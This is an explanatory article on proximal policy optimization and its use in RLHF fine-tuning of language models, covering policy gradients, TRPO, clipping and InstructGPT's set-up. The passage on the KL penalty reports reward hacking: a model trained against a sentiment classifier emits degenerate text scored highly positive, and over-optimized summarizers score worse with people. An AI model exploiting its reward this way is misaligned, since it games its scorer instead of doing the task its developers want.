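# Proximal policy optimization for fine-tuning language models

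## How a language model is trained by reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it improves a model by scoring the results of the model's actions and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a language model on human judgements of its text, and it later became the standard optimizer for that kind of training. Since 2023, simpler methods have replaced it for much of this training.

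PPO has four parts. The clipped objective is a loss function that stops rewarding a change to the model once the change has passed a set limit. The critic is a second model that predicts how well an unfinished response will score. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) turns the critic's predictions into a separate credit for each step. The training loop makes several updates from each batch of samples before generating new ones. Some papers use the name PPO for the clipped objective alone. Each of the four parts addresses a difficulty with REINFORCE, an older and much simpler method.

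### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every position the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the *state* is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action its probability in a given state, so the policy here is the language model itself. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the prompt as $x$ and the response as $y$, which gives

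$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The next state is the old one with the new token appended. Reinforcement learning allows for an environment that responds unpredictably, but when a model answers a single prompt, all the randomness comes from its own sampling.

A response usually receives a single score, given at the end. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and scored only complete summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human with AI feedback, likewise gives every token before the last a reward of zero. A single score makes it hard to tell which tokens contributed to it, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem. One way around this is to treat the entire response as a single action, taken in a single state, the prompt.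 *CPGD* (2025) lists both this formulation and the token-level one as widely used. In *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models, Lambert classifies PPO with GAE as token-level and REINFORCE as whole-response.

### Where the score comes from

No formula scores a summary for quality or a chatbot's reply for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its scores from people's choices instead. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations of a text and recorded which one they picked; Stiennon and colleagues used pairs. Both groups then took a language model, gave it a new output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to give the higher number to the text people had preferred. A network of this kind is a *reward model*. For pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

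$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, so the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

For some tasks, a program can score the output by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running generated code against a test suite. This score is called a *verifiable reward*. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, the last token receives a reward between 0 and 1 for success at the task. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes recipes that combine verifiable rewards with reward models. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ran a long stage of training on verifiable rewards and a later stage that used both.

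Either way, training starts from a model that already writes well, usually one that its developers have fine-tuned on example responses. RLHF keeps a frozen copy of this starting model, the *reference policy*, and charges the trained model for moving away from it. Ziegler and colleagues maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\beta$ sets the price. Averaged over the model's own responses, the log-ratio is the KL divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how much the two probability distributions differ. Hence the name *KL penalty*.

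The penalty is needed because a reward model learns from a limited sample of text, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to write positive continuations of fiction, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help. Stiennon and colleagues found a more gradual failure when they trained a range of summarizers with progressively weaker penalties. Labellers judged that light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A reward based on checking a maths answer gives the model less to exploit. Lambert reports in a lecture that training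 on verifiable rewards often uses a smaller penalty or none, and *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* sets $\beta$ to zero.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the average reward of the model's responses, $J(\theta)$. Gradient methods need to know how $J$ changes with each parameter, and here they meet an obstacle. The reward attaches to sampled text, which is discrete, so in general the derivative cannot pass from the score back through the text into the model. The way out is to differentiate the probabilities. For one prompt and a reward that does not itself depend on $\theta$,

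$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second step, the *log-derivative trick*, uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ to turn the sum into an average over responses drawn from the model, which sampling can estimate. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ splits into a sum with one term for each token. The resulting gradient of the average reward is called the *policy gradient*. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses it directly. It samples some responses, multiplies each one's log-probability gradient by its reward, averages the results, and takes a step.

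Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A, which scores 5, and B, which scores 4. The model has one parameter, the log-odds of A, and currently produces A with probability 0.2. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. Drawing A gives a gradient estimate of 5 × 0.8 = 4.0, and drawing B gives 4 × (−0.2) = −0.8. The average over many draws is 0.2 × 4.0 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.16. This is positive, so REINFORCE correctly makes A more probable on average, but only because the updates from A are large enough to outweigh the more frequent updates from B. Four draws in five produce B, and each of them moves the model in the wrong direction, making B more probable because its score is positive.

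The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The baseline may depend on the prompt or on the tokens so far, but not on the action being evaluated. (With $b$ set to $\beta$, the same identity removes the extra term that arises because the KL penalty contains $\theta$.) The baseline does change the variance of the estimates.

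| Baseline | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −0.8 | 0.16 | 1.92 |
| 4.2 (the model's average reward) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.0 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 2.08 |

With a baseline of 4.2, both draws give a gradient estimate in the right direction. The baseline also cuts the number of samples needed to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient from 144 to two or three. A bad baseline, such as 10, makes the noise slightly worse than having no baseline. Without a baseline, the noise in REINFORCE depends on the zero point of the reward model's scores, which is arbitrary.

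### Value, advantage and critic

The figure of 4.2 has a name. The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the reward the policy will earn on average from there on. $Q(s,a)$ is the same average given that the next action is $a$, and the *advantage* is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

In the example, A has an advantage of 0.8 and B has an advantage of −0.2. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) states that weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. The word "almost" is needed because, as the table shows, a baseline of 4.8 gives lower variance than the value in this case. However, nobody knows the best baseline in advance, whereas one can estimate the value.

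If the reward comes only at the end of a response, appending a token gives no immediate reward and leads to a known next state, so the token's advantage is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change it makes in the expected score. For example, if a model solves a maths problem half the time, a wrong step in the third line that cuts its chances to one in ten has an advantage of −0.4, and a harmless "therefore" has an advantage of about zero. Knowing these advantages would solve the credit assignment problem, but they are unknown because the true value of a half-written response is an average over all the ways of finishing it.

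PPO trains a *critic*, a model that predicts that value, alongside the policy. An alternative that takes less compute is to sample several responses to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. This provides a baseline only for the prompt as a whole. As Lambert points out in the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, methods without a critic give every token in a response the same advantage.

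### Bias and variance

An estimator is a method for guessing a quantity from samples. Its *variance* is how widely the guesses scatter, and its *bias* is the gap between their average and the true value. More samples reduce the effect of variance but not bias. Schulman and colleagues therefore consider bias the worse fault, since a biased gradient can lead training to a poor solution no matter how much data is used. They also note that the variance of the plain policy gradient grows with the number of steps between an action and its reward. A language model can write thousands of tokens before it receives a score.

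Training can use a critic's prediction as a baseline or in place of the reward that eventually came. As a baseline, an inaccurate critic adds some variance but no bias. Using the prediction in place of the reward removes the noise from everything sampled afterwards, but the critic's errors can then bias the gradient. If a critic in the two-response example wrongly predicted 3.9 for A and training relied on that prediction, the average gradient would be −0.016 instead of 0.16, and the model would learn to avoid its better response. PPO combines the two uses through GAE.

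### Samples from another policy

Everything so far assumes that the samples came from the current model, which makes them *on-policy*. REINFORCE needs on-policy data, and it can use each batch for only one step, because that step changes the model and the batch then comes from an older version. Data from any other policy are *off-policy*. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) lists the common sources: repeated updates on one batch, generation that runs in parallel with training and lags behind it, and small numerical differences between the program that generates text and the one that trains the model, which make even fresh samples slightly off-policy.

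An *importance weight* corrects for the difference. It is the probability of a sample under the model in training, divided by its probability under the *rollout policy*, the version that generated it. Suppose the batch came from the two-response model when A had probability 0.2, and updates have since raised this to 0.3. Each A in the batch now gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and each B a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The weighted average reward is 0.2 × 1.5 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.875 × 4 = 4.3, which is what the updated model would earn on fresh samples. (The rollout policy and the reference policy are both older versions of the model, and Lambert's lecture warns against confusing them. The rollout policy changes from batch to batch, while the reference policy stays frozen and serves only the KL penalty.)

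The correction is unbiased but can be useless for long text, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has become one per cent more probable, the response's weight is about 21,000, and that response will swamp the rest of the batch. PPO therefore weights each token by its own ratio alone. These ratios stay in a manageable range, but Han and Hu explain that they correct only for the choice of each token, not for the fact that the updated model might seldom have reached that point in the text. The resulting estimate of the true gradient is biased, and it is accurate only while the model remains close to the rollout policy.

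PPO's clipped objective discourages the policy from moving far from the one that generated the samples. Fakoor and colleagues argue that clipping has to address two separate problems: a single update may change the model too much, and old or mismatched samples may distort the update. The critic and GAE reduce the noise from a late reward, but they introduce some bias and require training a second network. These safeguards come from a field where the policy typically starts from random weights, whereas a language model starts from extensive pretraining and its developers can sample the same prompt as many times as their budget allows. These differences raise the question of which safeguards a language model needs.

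## From trust region policy optimization to PPO

PPO's clipped objective replaces a constraint in an earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO approximates a procedure that, in theory, never makes a policy worse.

### Why step size matters in control

In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own training data, so an oversized step can also spoil the data for later steps. The damage is more limited in supervised learning, where the data stay the same and later steps can undo it. For example, a simulated robot that can roughly walk produces samples of walking, which training can use to improve its gait. If a bad update makes the robot fall over immediately, the next batch consists of falls and contains almost no information about walking. When OpenAI released PPO, it cited this sensitivity to step size as a main reason policy gradient methods were hard to use.

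Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which training a policy reduces the data it needs to keep improving. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in another. As training makes it more likely to stay in the first state, it visits the second less often and so learns more slowly there. The share of time in the second state falls as low as one part in ten million, and the average reward stalls. Kakade and Langford computed this in the limit of infinitely small steps, so small steps alone do not prevent the problem. They proposed starting runs from a wide range of states and changing the policy conservatively. TRPO and PPO adopted only the conservative changes.

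Those changes have a second justification. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that values estimated for one policy are a good guide to another policy's performance when the two visit similar states, as similar policies do.

### The performance difference identity

Control tasks can run indefinitely, so researchers usually multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the rollout policy, $\pi$ for a candidate replacement, and $J$ for the average discounted reward. Kakade and Langford proved that

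$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The new policy's gain over the old one equals the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages, averaged over runs of the new policy. An action's advantage is on average $r_t + \gamma V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t)$, so every value except the first cancels in the sum. This leaves the discounted reward that the new policy earned minus $V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_0)$, which is what the old policy would have earned on average from the same start.

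The identity is exact, but nobody can use it directly to choose an update, because the average runs over states that the new policy would visit and the batch contains only states that the old one visited. The *surrogate objective* ignores the difference:

$$L(\pi) = J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, A_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

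The probability ratio, like PPO's per-token weights, corrects only for the choice of action. At $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as $J$. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore also raises $J$, but the matching gradients don't determine how small the step must be.

For example, suppose a cart reaches its target only if it receives exactly one push in two time steps. It stops short with no push and overshoots with two. The policy pushes with the same probability $q$ at each step, and $q$ is currently 0.1, so the cart succeeds with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Most runs contain no push, so pushing has a positive advantage on average, and the surrogate rises in a straight line as $q$ increases. At $q = 0.2$, the surrogate is 0.34 and the true success rate is 0.32. At $q = 1$, the surrogate is 1.62, which is impossible for a success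 rate, and the true rate is 0 because the cart always overshoots.

### The improvement bound

Kakade and Langford limited the damage by mixing policies. At each step, their updated policy follows the old policy with probability $1-\alpha$ and an improved one with probability $\alpha$, and they proved that the surrogate's error is then at most proportional to $\alpha^2$. Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies by redefining $\alpha$ as a distance between them. The distance is the *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or in other words the amount of probability that has moved. With $\alpha$ as the largest total variation in any state and $A_{\max}$ as the largest absolute advantage,

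$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The proof imagines running both policies with the same random numbers, arranged so that they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step. Until they first disagree, they visit identical states. The surrogate correctly counts the effect of that first disagreement and goes wrong only about later ones. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, which is where the square comes from. In the cart example, the surrogate correctly values one extra push but misses the consequence of two. Applied to two undiscounted steps, the same argument gives a penalty of $3.6\,(q-0.1)^2$:

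| Push probability $q$ | Surrogate | True success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old policy) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 1.62 | 0.00 | −1.30 |

The lower bound equals the true performance at the old policy and never exceeds it at any other policy. Any policy that raises the bound above its starting value must therefore perform at least as well as the raised bound. In the table, the bound peaks near $q = 0.32$, where it guarantees a success rate of at least 0.36 and the policy achieves 0.44. Repeating the procedure from the new policy can never lower performance if the advantages are exact.

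The squared total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, so Schulman and colleagues could replace $\alpha^2$ with the largest KL divergence in any state. The penalty coefficient is then $C = 4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tightens the total-variation bound by replacing the 4 with a 2. It also derives a version for text of finite length, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ is infinite without discounting. New methods still build on the original result, including one for language-model agents in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026).

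### How TRPO takes a step

Maximizing the bound would be safe but extremely slow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient $C$ is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$. Schulman and colleagues allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01 per update in their experiments. An update of that size incurs a penalty of at least 396 $A_{\max}$, but it can raise the surrogate by at most 20 $A_{\max}$, because it shifts at most 0.1 of the probability, each unit shifted is worth at most 2 $A_{\max}$, and the effective horizon is 100 steps. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that TRPO improves the policy when an update uses the full KL allowance.

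TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximizes $L(\pi)$ subject to the condition that the KL divergence from the old policy, averaged over the states in the batch, is at most $\delta$. The policies that meet this condition form the *trust region*. One update has four stages:

1. Run the current policy, and estimate the value of each action from the discounted rewards that followed it.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the surrogate and solve $Fx = g$ for a direction $x$, where the matrix $F$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the parameters change.
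3. Scale the direction by $\sqrt{2\delta / x^{\top}Fx}$, which would take the policy exactly to the edge of the trust region if the KL divergence were a quadratic function of the parameters.
4. Check the real surrogate and the real KL divergence at that point, and shorten the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit.

The direction $x$ is the *natural gradient*. An ordinary gradient step treats all parameters alike, even though a small change in one may transform the policy while a large change in another barely affects it. Multiplying by the inverse of $F$ corrects for this by favouring directions that improve the surrogate a lot for a given change in behaviour. $F$ is too large to write out. For the 33,500-parameter policy that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari video games, it would have over a billion entries. They instead used the conjugate gradient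 algorithm, which solves the equation by repeatedly multiplying $F$ by a vector, and found ten multiplications to be enough. Each product can be computed without storing $F$.

The check in the fourth stage, the *line search*, is needed because the earlier stages rely on approximations. Schulman and colleagues report that without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that wrecked the policy's performance.

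Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, so a simple implementation would spend over 90% of its computation on them. Schulman and colleagues used only a tenth of the data for this step, so all the multiplications together took about as much computation as one gradient. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) still calls TRPO highly inefficient for large problems because it has to solve a constrained optimization at every update. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun and Ellis, 2023) also describes it as computationally intensive, and notes that it needs a large number of fresh samples. In the original experiments, for example, TRPO collected a million time steps for each of its 200 updates on a simulated one-legged hopper.

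### From the theorem to the algorithm

Besides replacing the penalty with a limit, TRPO departs from the theorem in several ways. The theorem uses the largest policy change in any state, but TRPO limits only the average change across states, so the policy can still change drastically in a few of them. Schulman and colleagues could test the stricter limit only on a simple pole-balancing task, where learning was somewhat slower but otherwise similar. Later theory supports using the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a bound that penalizes average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) used a similar result to bound how much performance a trust-region update could lose, though this is weaker than guaranteeing improvement.

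The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from samples. Kakade and Langford allowed for estimation error, but for mixture policies and with the ability to restart from chosen states. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that their algorithm had no version that guaranteed improvement at every step under function approximation, which includes neural networks, and aims to provide one.

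The case for TRPO therefore depends on experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared it with several methods on simulated swimming, hopping and walking, averaging five runs of each. TRPO learned all three. An otherwise similar natural-gradient method, with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a KL limit, learned to swim but never learned to hop or walk forward, even after the researchers tuned its step size. This is direct evidence for controlling the size of each policy change. The results on seven Atari games, with one run per game, were mixed. TRPO scored 534.6 on Enduro against 470 for deep Q-learning, an established method, but on Breakout its better variant scored only 34.2 against 168.

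### PPO with a KL penalty

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps. They objected that TRPO was complicated and did not work with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, or with networks that share parameters between the policy and the critic. They also wanted to make many updates from each batch, but found that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changed the policy enough to destroy its performance.

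One of their two solutions returns to the penalty:

$$L^{\mathrm{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\,r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\,\big],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $r_t(\theta)$ now stands for the probability ratio, not a reward. No single value of $\beta$ suits every task or even every stage of one task, so the algorithm adjusts it. After each batch, it measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the result is more than 1.5 times a chosen target, $\beta$ doubles, and if it is less than the target divided by 1.5, $\beta$ halves. The starting value hardly matters because the adjustment is quick. (The KL penalty in RLHF is a separate one, measured from the reference policy.)

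### The clipped objective

The other solution, which became the standard one, has no KL term:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it, the two terms are equal and the objective is the ordinary surrogate. Outside it, the effect depends on the sign of the advantage:

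| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the action's probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the action's probability |

When a good action has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, it has already become 30% more probable. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant at 1.2, so its gradient is zero and this sample no longer raises the action's probability. If the ratio is 0.7, the good action has become less probable, which can happen because all states share the same network and an update that helps in one state can do harm in another. Clipping alone would fix the term at 0.8 and remove the gradient, so this sample would not correct the mistake. The minimum is the unclipped term, 0.7, whose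 gradient pushes the probability back up.

For an advantage of −1, the directions reverse. At a ratio of 0.7, the policy has already made a bad action 30% less probable. The minimum of −0.7 and −0.8 is the constant −0.8, so the sample contributes no gradient. At 1.3, the bad action has become more probable. The minimum is the unclipped −1.3, and its gradient lowers the probability.

All ratios equal 1 at the start of the first update on a fresh batch, provided the software computes the same probabilities for sampling and training. That update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step, and clipping can affect only later updates on the same batch. Clipping also cannot prevent one large step from moving a ratio well past the limit. Once that happens, the sample provides no gradient to move the ratio back, whereas a KL penalty pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves.

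Even at the exact maximum of the clipped objective, ratios can lie outside the clipping range. In the cart example, the ratio for pushing reaches 1.2 at $q = 0.12$, and samples of beneficial pushes then stop contributing to the gradient. But samples in which the cart mistakenly did nothing continue to lower the probability of "no push", and so raise that of "push", until the ratio for "no push" falls to 0.8 at $q = 0.28$. The objective peaks there, with the ratio for pushing at 2.8. The success rate at this peak is 0.40, up from 0.18, whereas maximizing the unclipped surrogate would reduce it to zero. Later experiments tested how far the ratios of control policies stray outside the range in practice.

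Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which can itself be far above the policy's true performance. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that without a KL term the objective is not in general a lower bound on performance, so the argument for guaranteed improvement no longer applies.

### Results on control tasks and Atari games

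In the main control experiments, PPO collected 2,048 time steps of experience at a time and made ten passes over each set in random batches of 64, for a total of 320 updates per set. When the policy and critic share a network, the loss also includes the critic's squared prediction error, and it can include a bonus for varied actions.

Schulman and colleagues first used seven simulated robotics tasks to compare ways of limiting the policy change. They did three training runs per task, each lasting a million time steps, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task was 1.

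| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Some limit clearly mattered when the policy was updated hundreds of times per batch, although the negative average comes from an extremely bad result on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The evidence that clipping is better than a KL penalty is much weaker. The best clipping score exceeds the best penalty score by 0.08, less than the 0.12 difference between clipping at 0.2 and at 0.3, and each task had only three runs. The table also doesn't include a version with a single update per batch, so it cannot show whether a policy trained that way would need clipping.

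With $\epsilon$ set to 0.2, the researchers then compared PPO with TRPO, the cross-entropy method (which searches for good parameters without gradients), two versions of the actor-critic method A2C, and a policy gradient method with an adaptive step size. They report that PPO did better than the others on almost all the control tasks. They show the results only as learning curves, so the size of PPO's advantage over TRPO is hard to judge.

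The Atari experiments compared PPO with A2C and with ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that reuses old experience. They covered 49 games, with three runs of each algorithm per game, and did not include TRPO.

| Measure | Games won by PPO | Games won by ACER | Games won by A2C | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

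PPO learned faster on most games, but ACER more often finished with the higher score. On Enduro, PPO ended with 758 points while both competitors scored zero, but on Video Pinball it scored about 37,000 to ACER's 156,000. Schulman and colleagues claimed that PPO balanced data efficiency, simplicity and running time well overall, not that it had the best final score on every game. Simplicity mattered a great deal in practice. PPO needed only a few lines of changes to an ordinary policy gradient program, and by the time of its release OpenAI had made it the default reinforcement learning algorithm there.

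## PPO applied to language models, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and then at Anthropic applied PPO to language models of up to 175 billion parameters. They changed the algorithm very little and worked mostly on the reward, which they built from human judgements and a KL penalty.

### One training iteration

InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models from OpenAI, makes a convenient example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3 models that they had fine-tuned on example responses. Each iteration of PPO then had six steps:

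1. Take a batch of 512 prompts and let the current model write a response to each. This version of the model is the rollout policy for the iteration.
2. Give each finished response to the reward model, which returns one score.
3. Compute the probability of every token in the response under the rollout policy and under the reference policy.
4. Combine the score and the probabilities into a reward for each token.
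5. Run the critic over the response to get a predicted value at every position, and use GAE to turn the rewards and predictions into advantages.
6. Update the policy with the clipped objective, and update the critic to reduce its squared prediction error, working through the batch in smaller pieces.

The software then discards the responses and returns to the first step with the updated model. Ouyang and colleagues generated 256,000 responses over 500 iterations. They had about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times, with a new response each time.

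The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so generating a response of 1,000 tokens, about the limit for InstructGPT, takes 1,000 sequential passes through the network. Once the text exists, a single pass gives the probabilities or values at all positions.

### The four models

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, point out that PPO is hard to train and scale up because it has to coordinate four models.

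| Model | What it does in each iteration | Does PPO update it? | Starting point in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | Supervised fine-tuned GPT-3 |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come at each position | Yes | Copy of the reward model |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No | Model trained on human rankings |
| Reference policy | Supplies token probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Same supervised model as the policy |

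Before the updates begin, the software stores the probability that the rollout policy gave each sampled token. The probability ratio requires nothing else from the rollout policy, so the software does not need to keep that policy as a fifth network.

The policy and the critic need far more memory than frozen models of the same size, because training stores their gradients and, with the Adam optimizer that Ouyang and colleagues used, two running averages for every parameter. Stiennon and colleagues made all their models the same size, so a run with a 6.7-billion-parameter policy involved about 27 billion parameters in total. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a critic of 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion instead of 700 billion.

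They also chose the smaller size because reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for a critic. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models produced equally good policies.

A critic can share a network with the policy, which saves memory. Ziegler and colleagues used this design. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network, because with shared parameters, updates to the critic could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

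### A reward for every token

The reward model gives one score per response, while the KL penalty can be spread over the tokens. The log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so each token can carry its own share of the penalty:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbf{1}[t = T]\; r(x, y).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the rollout policy, $T$ is the position of the last token, and $\mathbf{1}[t = T]$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a response has four tokens, the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model gives a score of 1.0:

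| Token | Log-ratio to the reference | KL term | Score | Reward | Sum of rewards from this token on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | – | −0.02 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | – | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The third token has a log-ratio of 0.5, so the rollout policy gave it $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the probability it had under the reference policy. The penalty for this is 0.05. The second token receives a small bonus because it is less probable than under the reference. Individual log-ratios can be negative, but the average of their sum over a response is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The four rewards add up to 0.94, which matches the penalized reward for the whole response, 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.6.

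Spreading the penalty across tokens affects how much credit each token gets. A token cannot affect the rewards that came before it, so PPO evaluates it by the sum of the rewards from that point on, shown in the last column. If the entire penalty were applied with the score, every token would have a sum of 0.94, and the fourth token's sum would include the penalties for the three choices before it. The average gradient would be the same, because a penalty that does not depend on the current choice acts like a baseline, but the individual estimates would usually be noisier.

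Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, a term for tasks that consist of a single action. Their reward model scores the response as a whole, but each token has its own KL penalty and advantage, so the optimizer works at the token level.

### The rollout policy and the reference policy

These two older versions of the model do different jobs:

| | Rollout policy | Reference policy |
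|---|---|---|
| Which model it is | The policy at the start of the current iteration | The supervised model at the start of the run |
| When it changes | Every iteration | Never during the run |
| Where it appears | In the probability ratio of the clipped objective | In the KL penalty, which is part of the reward |
| Why it is there | Advantage estimates become unreliable far from the policy that produced the samples | Reward-model scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text |

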